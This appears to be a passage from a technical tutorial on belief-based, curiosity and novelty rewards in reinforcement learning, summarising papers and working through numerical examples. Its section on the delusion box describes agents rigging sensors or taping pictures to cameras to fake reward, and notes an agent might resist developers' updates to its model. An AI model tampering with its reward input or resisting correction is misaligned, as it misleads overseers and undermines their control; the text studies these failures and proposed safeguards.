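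Rewards for confidence and for information gain also encourage different behaviour over time. A robot that is certain receives the highest confidence reward at every step while it stays certain, but no reward for information gain. Without discounting, a robot's information-gain rewards add up to its entropy at the start minus its entropy at the end, as with the rewards for reducing hunger.

Changes in entropy can also make useful evidence look harmful. If the robot assigns room 1 a probability of 0.8 and the camera then indicates room 2, that probability drops to 0.5 and the entropy of the robot's belief rises by 0.28 bits. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the old belief to the new one instead counts any movement of the belief as a gain, in this case 0.32 bits. For a hidden fact that does not change, the reduction in entropy and the divergence have the same average over the possible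 observations, so an agent planning one step ahead would pick the same camera with either.

If an agent can act on the world, a reward for confidence can also encourage it to control what it is meant to observe. For example, a robot that locks the person in room 1 becomes sure of the person's location without getting any better at observing. The camera network cannot do this, because in its model the choice of cameras does not affect where people go.

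### Can an agent steer its own beliefs?

If a reward depends on what an agent believes, the agent might seem to have a reason to believe whatever pays. An ideal Bayesian agent can't plan to do this. For any fact that its action does not change, its expected belief after an observation equals its belief now:

$$\sum_o \Pr(o|a,b)\,b^{a,o}(s)=b(s)$$

where $b^{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. Suppose the robot is at 0.8 for room 1. It expects the camera to name room 1 with a probability of 0.68, which would take it to 0.94, and to name room 2 with a probability of 0.32, which would take it to 0.5. The average of the two is 0.8. If the robot expected to end up higher, it should already be higher.

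*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates the rule with the example of a fridge. An agent's belief about whether there is milk inside should not change when it decides to look, but it should change when it sees milk.

The agent can still choose what to observe. In the example, one more reading lowers the robot's entropy from 0.72 to 0.54 bits on average, so a reward for confidence gives it a reason to look. If the reward were instead the probability the robot assigns to room 1, its expected reward would be 0.8 whether it looked or not. A convex reward therefore encourages the agent to make informative observations but not to favour a particular conclusion.

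### The delusion box

The rule assumes that the agent understands where its observations come from. In Everitt and Hutter's example, someone who looks into the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes learns nothing about whether there is milk, provided they remember the picture is there. An agent that treats the picture as ordinary evidence could make itself believe there is milk.

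Ring and Orseau (2011) studied what idealised agents would do with a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. They considered agents that seek reward, a goal they can recognise in their observations, accurate predictions of their observations, or knowledge. They argued that only the knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box to delude itself. The box can supply fake rewards, fake signs of success or perfectly predictable observations, but an agent that already knows what the box will show learns nothing from it.

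Orseau worked out the knowledge-seeking agent in more detail. The agent gives a weight to every hypothesis in a large class and prefers observations to which those hypotheses together assigned low probability. If the world involves no chance, such observations eliminate the most hypotheses. With eight equally weighted hypotheses, a test that splits them four against four yields one bit of information whatever the result, while a test on which all eight agree yields none. In a world with chance, this agent could keep watching coin tosses, which are improbable but teach it nothing. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter later replaced this preference with a preference for expected information gain.

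Everitt and Hutter compare two ways to build an agent that does a task. A *reward agent* maximises the reward it expects to observe. A *utility agent* maximises $\sum_s B(s|a)\,u(s)$, where $B(s|a)$ is its own probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$ and $u(s)$ is how good that state is. A capable reward agent playing chess might rig its sensor to report a win. The utility agent has no reason to do this, because the sensor reading does not appear in its objective. Everitt and Hutter compare this to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that offers pleasant delusions, which a reward agent would enter but a utility agent would not.

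The utility agent's objective is linear in its beliefs, just like the reward in an ordinary POMDP. This objective protects against delusion because it scores the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings. But someone has to write $u$ in terms of the agent's internal representation of the world, which may be unreadable if the agent is a neural network.

Everitt and Hutter would rather have the agent learn $u$ from the rewards it receives, but then it can rig the evidence about $u$. To prevent this, they give the agent two predictions of the next reward, one from its model of the world and one from its beliefs about which states are good, and allow only actions for which the two agree. Suppose the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and the agent has no idea which chess positions are wins. Under its beliefs about $u$, a reward of 1 has probability ⅓. Under its model of the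 world, a rigged sensor would report 1 every time, so the predictions disagree and the agent may not rig the sensor. Everitt and Hutter proved that the restricted agent aims only at good states, in a simplified setting with one action and one reward. It is still an open question how to make the two predictions agree reliably when nothing is rigged.

### When belief-based rewards keep an agent on task

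Everitt and colleagues treat the delusion box as a case of tampering with the input to a reward function. In their example, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area, and its reward is the number of diamonds it currently sees there. It can also tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The agent gets the highest reward by covering its whole view with pictures and then going to the goal area.

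Everitt and colleagues then consider Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to compute the reward from the agent's belief about the diamonds. An agent that remembers taping up the pictures won't believe that it has moved any diamonds, so it gets no reward for the pictures. They find that the proposal works only if several conditions hold.

The reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent stores 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and further training changes its internal code so that the same confidence is stored as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour, even though the world had not changed. If the agent takes such changes into account when it plans, it may have a reason to protect its current predictive model, even from its developers' updates. An agent that plans as if its current model will stay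 in use has no such reason, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

The agent's beliefs also have to include the facts the task depends on. A model trained to predict observations will represent the diamonds' real positions only if some future observation could reveal them. The grid example meets this condition because adding a fifth picture makes all the pictures fall off and uncovers the camera. If the pictures could never come off, the model could predict every future observation without keeping track of the diamonds.

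Even when these conditions hold, a belief can't contain more information than the history it summarises. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a history-based reward can express any task that a belief-based reward can. The advantage of the belief is practical, since it condenses a long history into the information the agent already uses to plan. They leave the question of which kind of reward is easier to design or train to experiments.

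### Recent planning work

Robots already plan with belief-dependent rewards when they explore an area, work out their own position, or build a map while moving through it. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. A robot in a continuous world often represents its belief by a large sample of weighted guesses, called particles. Zhitnikov and colleagues note that common entropy estimates take time proportional to the square of the number of particles, so doubling the sample quadruples the work. The planner repeats this calculation for every future belief it evaluates. They replaced the full estimate with upper and lower bounds that are faster to compute because they use only part of the sample. Their planner tightens these bounds only when they are too loose to identify the best action. In simulations, it ran significantly faster and chose the same actions as the full calculation.

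*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) applies beliefs to reward machines. In one task, the agent must fetch coffee and then go to the office, but if its sensors are unreliable, it may not know whether it has the coffee. It therefore keeps a belief about which stage it has reached, and receives extra rewards based on that belief to guide its learning. The agent also learns the reward machine itself from noisy experience. It did about as well as agents with handwritten reward machines and better than a neural network that had to learn its own memory of the past.

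The hidden state can also be how the environment responds to actions. In *Active Learning of MDP Models*, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues consider an agent that does not know how likely each action is to lead to each state. The agent keeps a belief over the possible probabilities and receives a belief-dependent reward for narrowing them down, so it has something to learn even without an assigned task. Larger neural agents seldom have an exact distribution over possible environments, so their curiosity bonuses use estimates of information gain or substitutes such as prediction error.

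## How does a curiosity reward work?

A curiosity reward is a bonus based on how well an agent predicts the consequences of its own actions. Some versions reward the agent for making bad predictions, and others reward it for improving its predictions. The agent needs only a model that predicts the next observation, not a probability for every way the world might be, so designers can use these rewards with video games and robot cameras.

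The usual reason for adding such a bonus is that the task reward is rare. In a large maze where only the exit pays, an agent that moves at random may never get there, so it receives nothing to learn from. The designer therefore trains the agent on the sum

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_{\text{bonus}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the bonus counts.

### From error to improvement

*A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed rewarding an agent whenever its *world model*, a network that predicts the next observation, made a mistake. The agent would then take actions that led to surprises more often. As the model learned from the surprises, its errors and the agent's rewards would shrink, and the agent would get "bored" and turn to things the model could not yet predict. Schmidhuber (2010) dated this version to 1990.

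His next paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), describes two problems with rewarding the model's errors. If part of the environment is random, the model keeps making errors there, so the agent keeps collecting rewards even though the model has nothing left to learn. Rewarding errors also draws the agent to the hardest things first, when it might do better to start with easy ones.

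Schmidhuber's solution was to reward *learning progress*. A second network, the confidence module, learns how large the world model's error tends to be in each situation. After each observation, the reward is the drop in this expected error. He tested the method in a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random. He did not compare the method with his earlier one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding progress instead of error.

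### A lever and a coin

Researchers now call the first difficulty the *noisy-television problem*, because an agent that seeks prediction errors could watch a screen of static indefinitely. An example with a lever and a coin shows how it works.

The lever always has the same effect. The model's squared error is 1 on the first pull, and each pull halves it. The coin gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Suppose the agent knows that the coin is fair and the model already makes the best single prediction, 0.5. This prediction is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the squared error stays at 0.25. To calculate information gain, suppose also that the agent knows the lever has one of two effects and at first considers them equally likely.

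| Attempt | Lever: error | Lever: learning progress | Lever: information gain (bits) | Coin: error | Coin: learning progress | Coin: information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total over all attempts | 2 | 1 | 1 | No limit | 0 | 0 |

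An agent rewarded for error does best by pulling the lever twice, then switching to the coin by the fourth attempt at the latest and flipping it forever. With a discount of 0.9, endless coin flips are worth 0.25 ÷ 0.1 = 2.5. Suppose the coin were in room 1 of the corridor, where walking to the exit is worth 8.1. If the designer multiplied the bonus by four, endless flips would be worth 10, and the agent would never leave.

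The other two rewards are both zero for the coin. They differ for the lever because an ideal Bayesian learner learns what the lever does from one pull, while a neural network learns in small steps.

An agent that does not know whether a coin is fair can learn about its bias by flipping it. If the agent starts out considering every bias equally likely, it gains on average 0.28 bits of information about the bias from the first flip and 0.20 bits from the second. If the coin is fair, one more flip after the first hundred adds about 0.007 bits on average.

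Learning progress is also easy to mismeasure. Suppose a model predicts the probability that a fair coin will land heads, and moves its prediction a fifth of the way toward each result. After heads, the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.16. If the designer measures progress by retesting the model on the same flip, the agent receives a reward of 0.09 even though its prediction has become worse. Schmidhuber's confidence module reduces this problem by tracking the average error instead of the error on a single flip.

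### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Learning progress looks better than prediction error in this comparison, but for many years it was hard to compute for agents that see images. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure it. They went back to rewarding prediction error and tried to stop the agent from predicting things not worth predicting.

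Their example is an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. If it has to predict every pixel, it will always be wrong about the leaves, and will always get a reward for looking at them. Pathak and colleagues wanted the agent to predict the things it can control and the things that can affect it, such as another driver's car, and to ignore everything else. Their *Intrinsic Curiosity Module* works in four steps:

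1. An *encoder* $\phi$ turns each observation into a shorter list of numbers, called features. In their experiments, an observation was four small grey frames, or 7,056 pixels, and the encoder reduced it to 288 features.
2. An *inverse model* receives the features from before and after an action, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$, and guesses which action the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder as well as the inverse model.
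3. A *forward model* receives $\phi(s_t)$ and the action $a_t$, and predicts the next features. The prediction is $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
4. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features, multiplied by half of a constant $\eta$:

$$r_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

With only two features, the forward model might predict (0.2, 0.9) when the actual features are (0.6, 0.6). The squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, so with $\eta = 1$ the reward is 0.125.

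The curiosity reward depends on what the encoder keeps. If the encoder keeps every detail, the forward model has to predict unpredictable ones, such as the movement of leaves, and its error never goes away. If the encoder gives every observation the same features, the forward model can predict them trivially, and the reward drops to 0 everywhere. Training the encoder with an inverse model, which predicts the agent's action from the features, prevents both problems. Features that are always the same can't be used to predict the action, and the leaves don't help predict it, so the encoder isn't trained to represent them.

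This protection is incomplete because the encoder is trained only to keep information that helps the inverse model identify the agent's latest action. It may therefore leave out a car that is about to hit the agent if the agent cannot influence the car. And if the agent has a remote control for the television, a new picture on the screen is evidence that it pressed the button. Training then favors encoding the screen, which brings the noise back into the reward.

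Most of the calculation happens inside the learner. The two observations and the action come from the agent's history, but the encoder and the forward model are learned networks. Even the "actual" features come from the learner's encoder. The bonus is therefore an internal-state reward, as long as the module counts as part of the learning system.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze from the game *Doom*, with a reward of 1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, the learning algorithm soon succeeded with curiosity but failed without it. At 350 steps, the curious agent got a perfect score in two of three runs, while a version that predicted pixels never succeeded. The pixel version also struggled at the shorter distance when white noise covered 40 per cent of the picture, though the full module still got a perfect score. Pathak and colleagues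 also replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and no agent trained that way found the vest, so an unpredictable reward was not enough by itself.

They also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward. It got through more than 30 per cent of the first level, and learned to dodge and kill enemies because dying kept it from seeing new parts of the game. It could not jump a pit that required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, so it always died there and never received a reward for seeing the rest of the level.

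The agent could also lose what it had learned. When Pathak and colleagues moved it to the third level, it covered an average distance of 319 without further training, but only 98 after more training on that level with the curiosity reward. It couldn't get past one point, and once everything before that point had become predictable, it received almost no reward and its policy slowly got worse.

### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

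A year later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran the largest early test of curiosity. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, they trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as the only reward. The environments were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two-player Pong, two mazes, and two physics simulations in which the agent juggled balls or controlled a four-legged walker. They used game scores only to evaluate the agents.

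The researchers also hid the end of each episode from the agents, because this signal can give away the task. In the game *Breakout*, for example, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to get a high score. Without the signal, death only sends the agent back to the start of the game. The agents learned to avoid dying anyway, because the start was the part they could predict best.

Burda and colleagues compared four kinds of features. They argued that good features should be compact, keep all the important information, and stay fixed during training. If the features change, the forward model has to predict targets that keep changing.

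| Features | Compact? | Keep what matters? | Stay fixed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No | Yes | Yes | Poor in every environment |
| Network with random, fixed weights | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Beat random play in 70% of Atari games |
| Features from an inverse model | Yes | Maybe | No | Beat random play in 75% of Atari games |
| Autoencoder (a network that compresses images) | Yes | Yes | No | Good on some games, but unstable |

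Random features did surprisingly well, given that nobody had trained them to represent anything. Burda and colleagues suggest that Atari's images may be simple enough for a random network to preserve the information that matters. Trained features did better when the agent moved to a new level of *Super Mario Bros.* with different colours, where skills learned with random features did not carry over.

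With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, up from 128, the *Super Mario Bros.* agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When both players in Pong were trained with a curiosity reward, their rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

But in roughly a quarter of the Atari games, even the better features did not beat random play, and in some, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. Burda and colleagues think the curiosity reward often aligns with the game's score because game designers reward players by showing them new things. If they are right, the results depend on the choice of environments, and we should expect curiosity to help less in environments that weren't designed to reward exploration.

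Burda and colleagues also tested the noisy television in a nine-room maze with a reward only at the goal. Before the television was added, agents without curiosity never found the goal, and agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television on the wall and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some runs eventually reached the goal consistently. They note that this can happen without randomness, because a model that is too small or an agent that cannot see enough of its surroundings also produces errors that never go away.

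### Information gain in a neural network

Because prediction errors can come from noise, a designer can reward changes in the model's beliefs instead. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to estimate the size of these changes, called information gain, for a neural network. Its network has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight, rather than a single number, and $\sigma$ measures how uncertain the model is about that weight.

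After each step, the algorithm works out how these means and standard deviations would change if the model learned from the latest observation. The total reward is

$$r' = r + \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(\theta;\phi_{t+1})\,\|\,q(\theta;\phi_t)\big]$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $q$ is the model's belief about them. Here $\phi_t$ means the list of all the means and standard deviations at step $t$, and not an encoder. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief has moved.

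Suppose an observation changes the belief about one weight from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The divergence is

$$\tfrac12\left(0.8^2+0.5^2-1-\ln 0.8^2\right)\approx 0.17$$

in natural units, or 0.24 bits. The bonus adds up such terms over all the weights. Once the model has seen enough coin flips, another flip hardly moves the belief, and the bonus fades even though the prediction error does not.

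An exact update would be too slow, so the algorithm takes a single approximate step for each observation. It also divides each bonus by the typical size of recent bonuses, which keeps the rewards on a similar scale while the model learns.

Houthooft and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks with rare rewards, such as getting an underpowered car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding noise to their movements almost never reached the goal, and agents given a bonus for prediction error did not do well either. Agents given the information-gain bonus reached the goal in most cases. But if $\eta$ was too large, they explored at the expense of the task.

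Pathak and colleagues later reported a mean score of 46.1 per cent for VIME in the *Doom* maze, against 100 per cent for their module. The two agents used different learning algorithms, and the settings for VIME came from another research group, so the comparison is weak evidence about which bonus is better.

### Disagreement between models

A cheaper way to estimate what a model doesn't know is to train several models and see whether they agree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five forward models. Each starts with different weights and learns from a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

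$$r_t=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\|f_i(x_t,a_t)-\bar f(x_t,a_t)\big\|^2$$

where $f_i$ is the prediction of model $i$, $\bar f$ is the average prediction, and $k$ is the number of models.

Early in training, five models might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the coin. Their average is 0.5 and their variance, which is the reward, is 0.08. After many flips, all five predict about 0.5 and the reward is close to 0, even though each is still wrong by about 0.5 on every flip. The method's weakness is that models that share a mistake also agree, so the agent gets no reward for finding it.

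The reward depends on the current observation, the action and the models, but not on the next observation, so the agent could compute it before acting. This makes disagreement an unusually clear case of an internal-state reward, since the result of the action has no effect on the reward for it. The algorithm can also calculate directly how a small change in the action would change the reward, instead of discovering this by trial and error.

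In a test with handwritten digits, a picture of a 0 always led to another 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward based on prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, however much the agent had seen. The reward based on disagreement fell almost to zero for both. Disagreement also worked better than prediction error in a maze that had a television with a remote control, and about as well when the television was absent.

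The researchers then trained a real robot arm to explore objects on a table. After 700 interactions, they tested it on objects it had not seen. The arm touched them in about 67 per cent of its actions, compared with 17 per cent for random actions and 1 per cent for an arm rewarded for prediction error. Part of that gap may come from the training method, because only the first arm learned by calculating the reward's slope directly. This method was limited to short tasks because the models could not predict far ahead.

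### New ways to measure learning progress

Recent work has returned to Schmidhuber's second proposal with methods that scale to images. One approach rewards the agent where its current model predicts better than an older version of that model. One of the rewards in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), a study of exploration in a simulated zebrafish, does this with a copy of the forward model whose weights move 1 per cent of the way toward the current weights at each update.

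Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, replace the old copy with a second network that predicts how large the previous model's error would have been. The reward is

$$r_t = g(o_t,a_t)-\varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the current model's squared error, and $g$ is the expected logarithm for the model before its last update. Because of the logarithm, the lever pays 0.69 each time an update halves its error, whether from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.25 to 0.125. The coin pays 0. The second network is necessary because a particular old model can be right by luck, which would make the reward negative even when the current model has learned something.

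Hou and colleagues describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, but they prove only that the reward is never less than a fixed multiple of the information gain and that the two reach 0 together. This is somewhat weaker, because the reward could still rank two observations differently from information gain. The proof also assumes a simple kind of noise that is independent from step to step. In their experiments with noisy versions of digit images, a 3D maze and Atari games, the reward settled faster than those of rival methods, and the agent explored more of the maze and earned higher Atari scores.

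*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) also separates errors that learning can reduce from errors that it cannot, and rewards the cumulative improvement in the model's predictions. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) measures learning progress from how the network's weights change. A *gradient* is the weight change computed from one observation, and *momentum* is a running average of recent gradients. Heads and tails shift the coin prediction in opposite directions, so their gradients tend to cancel out in the average, while the gradients from pulling the lever all point the same way.

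Schmidhuber suggested in 1991 that the reward could be based on changes in the model's weights. Such a reward depends more on internal state than prediction error does, because two networks with different weights can make identical predictions.

### Can a model learn without changing its weights?

All of these methods have to keep training the world model while the agent explores, which is slow. Some large networks can avoid this through *in-context learning*, where their predictions improve as they read more examples, although their weights stay the same. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a network's predictions are enough to compute a good curiosity reward. They trained a network on records of random actions in many related environments, then froze its weights and used its predictions to reward an exploring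 agent.

One study compared three curiosity rewards with information gain, which it treated as the ideal. The first is *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictive network gave to an observation. The second is learning progress, measured by how much better the network would predict the same observation after learning from it. The third, which the study proposed, hides one observation from the network and measures how much worse the network predicts everything that comes later.

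The coin with an unknown bias shows how the three differ. Before the first flip, the probability of heads is ½. After one head, it rises to ⅔. For the first flip, the average rewards are:

| Reward | Bits |
|---|---|
| Surprisal | 1 |
| Learning progress on the same flip | 0.42 |
| Information gain | 0.28 |
| Improvement on later flips, with two later flips | 0.13 |
| Improvement on later flips, with one later flip | 0.08 |

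Surprisal is too high by 0.72 bits, which is the average randomness of the coin. Learning progress is also too high, because the agent uses the same result to update its belief and to test it. The third reward is too low at first, because the agent would have learned some of the same things from later flips. It approaches 0.28 bits as the number of later flips grows.

Elmoznino and colleagues proved that this ordering holds whenever the result of an action depends only on the action and on the hidden facts, as in a series of separate experiments. In most reinforcement learning problems, the result also depends on the state the agent is in. They proved that no reward that uses a finite number of the network's predictions can match information gain on average in every environment of this kind.

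The obstacle is that an observation can help predict the next one without teaching the agent anything about how the world works. If an agent in a slippery corridor sees which room it has landed in, it can better predict where it will be a step later, even if it already knows exactly how slippery the floor is. The third reward counts this kind of help too. A reward for learning progress has a different problem, since the network would have to predict a step again after learning from it, and a frozen network has no general way to do this. In separate experiments, the designer can get around this by having the network predict what would happen if the agent repeated the same action.

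The experiments covered only the favourable case. In one, the agent chose where to measure an unknown function, and some areas gave much noisier readings than others. The agent rewarded for surprisal headed for the noisy areas and learned less about the function than an agent that measured at random. The other two rewards did as well as a reward for the task itself.

In the code-breaking game Mastermind, all three rewards worked when the feedback was reliable. When one colour in each game produced random feedback, surprisal again did worse than random play, while the other two still did well. Results were similar in a third environment, where the agent had to discover how potions transform stones. In the noisy version of that environment, the reward for improving later predictions did best.

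Elmoznino and colleagues identify several obstacles to wider use of the method. The network learned from random actions, so its predictions may get worse when a skilled explorer collects very different data. It can process only a limited amount of experience, and the rewards are available only at the end of an episode. They also note that large language models are often badly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities do not match how often things happen.

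Because the network is frozen, this reward is behaviour-based, like one from a probe on a frozen copy, even though it is given for information. It measures what an ideal learner could have learned from the agent's experience, which may be much more than the agent itself learned.

Whether that still counts as curiosity depends on the definition. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which argues that language-model agents should investigate, identifies four ingredients of curiosity in the older literature: a model that predicts the environment, updates to that model from current experience, a reward for improving the model, and actions chosen in relation to that reward. The frozen network has the second ingredient only if reading new observations counts as an update.

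The many versions of curiosity are hard to compare because each paper tends to use its own agent and tests. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 internal objectives in one common system, in which the agent learns a world model from the experience it collects, and measured how well that experience prepared the agent for new visual tasks. The best results, both without further training and after a few examples, came from a novelty reward that combined a memory of the current episode with a memory of the agent's whole life.

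## How does a novelty reward work?

A novelty reward is a bonus for reaching situations that are unfamiliar to the agent. It requires only an estimate of how similar the present situation is to earlier ones, whereas most curiosity rewards require a prediction of what will happen next. The simplest method is to count visits to each situation. Later methods replaced the count with a learned estimate, so the reward came to depend on what the agent had learned as well as where it had been.

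### Counting visits

Let $N(s)$ be the number of times the agent has been in state $s$, including the present visit. The usual count bonus is

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets its size. With $\beta = 1$, it falls more slowly than a bonus of $1/N$:

| Visits | $1/\sqrt{N}$ | $1/N$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

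The bonus uses a square root because the error in an average of $N$ observations is typically proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. An agent that has tried an action four times as often is therefore about half as uncertain about the action's average reward, and gets half the bonus.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, describe an algorithm by Strehl and Littman that keeps a separate count for each action in each state and puts the bonus inside the Bellman equation:

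$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[\hat R(s,a)+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The hats mark the agent's own estimates of the rewards and probabilities. Because the bonus is part of the equation, it also raises the value of the states that lead to it. If the corridor agent has rarely gone right from room 3, it has a reason to leave room 1, even if it knows rooms 1 and 2 well.

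Strehl and Littman proved a limit on how far this agent falls short of the best policy. Kolter and Ng later showed that no algorithm whose bonus stays below $\beta/N$ can give the usual guarantee of near-optimal behaviour, because the bonus fades before the agent has explored enough.

An exact count depends only on the agent's history, so this bonus is behaviour-based. It also keeps the agent from getting stuck on the coin, as the error-seeking agent did. A coin has only two faces, and the bonus for each fades as the agent sees it more often, however unpredictable the flips are.

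### Pseudo-counts

Counting stops working when states rarely repeat. An Atari screen may show moving enemies, a score and a timer, so the agent rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. Nearly every screen then counts as new and earns the same bonus, which doesn't help the agent decide where to explore.

Bellemare and colleagues wanted a count that similar screens could share. They started with a *density model*, which gives each possible screen a probability based on the screens seen so far, ignoring their order. If the agent has often seen a room with the enemy on the left, a good density model also gives a fairly high probability to the same room with the enemy on the right.

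A screen with a probability of 0.10 could have appeared once in 10 steps or 1,000 times in 10,000, so the probability alone isn't enough to work out the count. But one more appearance would raise the frequency a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second, so the count can be calculated from the probability and the size of that increase.

Let $p$ be the model's probability for a screen before it learns from the current appearance, and $p'$ its probability for the same screen afterwards. If the model were keeping exact counts, with $N$ appearances in $n$ steps, we would have

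$$p=\frac{N}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad p'=\frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

The first equation gives $n = N/p$. Putting this into the second gives $p'(N/p+1)=N+1$, and solving for $N$ gives the *pseudo-count*:

$$N=\frac{p\,(1-p')}{p'-p}$$

With $p = 0.10$ and $p' = 0.11$, the pseudo-count is 0.10 × 0.89 ÷ 0.01 = 8.9. The model has changed as much as if it had seen the screen 8.9 times in 89 steps. If the probability starts at 0.10 but changes by a different amount, the result is quite different:

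| $p$ | $p'$ | Pseudo-count | Bonus, $1/\sqrt{N}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 | 89.9 | 0.11 |

The rows could describe three agents that have the same history but whose density models learn at different speeds. So if the density model counts as part of the learning system, the bonus is an internal-state reward.

For the formula to work, seeing a screen must never lower the probability the model assigns to it, or the pseudo-count would be negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which replaced the original pixel model with a neural network, adds that the model must learn more slowly over time. For example, if a model always moves its probability for the latest screen a tenth of the way toward 1, a probability of 0.10 rises to 0.19, which gives a pseudo-count of 0.9. The formula reduces to $N = 9p$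 for this model, so the pseudo-count never passes 9, however often the agent sees the screen, and the bonus never fades away.

Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-counts in *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent repeatedly waited for 250,000 frames and then walked up for 250,000. The cars were in different places at each crossing, so counting identical screens would not have shown what the crossings had in common. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings. It correctly stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, since the chicken had reached the top 1,285 times and been at the start about 140,000 times. Both pseudo-counts were a fraction of the true figures, so they are better for comparing how often situations occur than for counting visits.

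Pseudo-counts are also closely related to curiosity. The logarithm of $p'/p$ measures how much the density model improved on the current screen, and Bellemare and colleagues call it the *prediction gain*. They proved that, for a model that averages over many hypotheses, information gain is at most the prediction gain, which is at most $1/\sqrt{N}$. A pseudo-count bonus should therefore make an agent explore at least as much as a bonus for information gain. In the example with a pseudo-count of 8.9, the prediction gain is 0.095 and the bonus is 0.34.

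### Random network distillation

A density model for images is extra work to build, and its pseudo-counts are hard to compute when many copies of a game run in parallel. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, got rid of the density model. They relied on the fact that a neural network usually makes smaller errors on inputs similar to those it has trained on. Their method needs two networks:

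1. The *target network* has random weights that never change. It turns a screen $x$ into a list of numbers, $f(x)$.
2. The *predictor* receives the same screen and tries to produce the same list. Its output is $\hat f(x)$.
3. The bonus is the squared distance between the two lists:

$$\big\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\big\|^2$$

4. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce this distance on the screens the agent has visited.

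Suppose the target network turns a screen into (0.3, −0.8) and the predictor outputs (0.1, −0.2). The bonus is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. After some training on similar screens, the predictor might output (0.3, −0.7), and the bonus drops to 0.01. The target's numbers are arbitrary and only give the predictor something to learn, so its remaining error shows how much it has trained on screens of this kind.

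Burda and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit the predictor had seen, the smaller its error on new pictures of it. In this test, ordinary training did not teach the predictor to copy the target network perfectly. This answered the objection that such copying, which is possible in principle, would reduce the bonus to zero even on screens the agent had never seen.

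They list four sources of prediction error, and their method removes two of them:

| Source of error | Predicting the next screen | Predicting the random network |
|---|---|---|
| Too few similar examples | Yes | Yes, and this is the novelty signal |
| Random outcomes | Yes | No |
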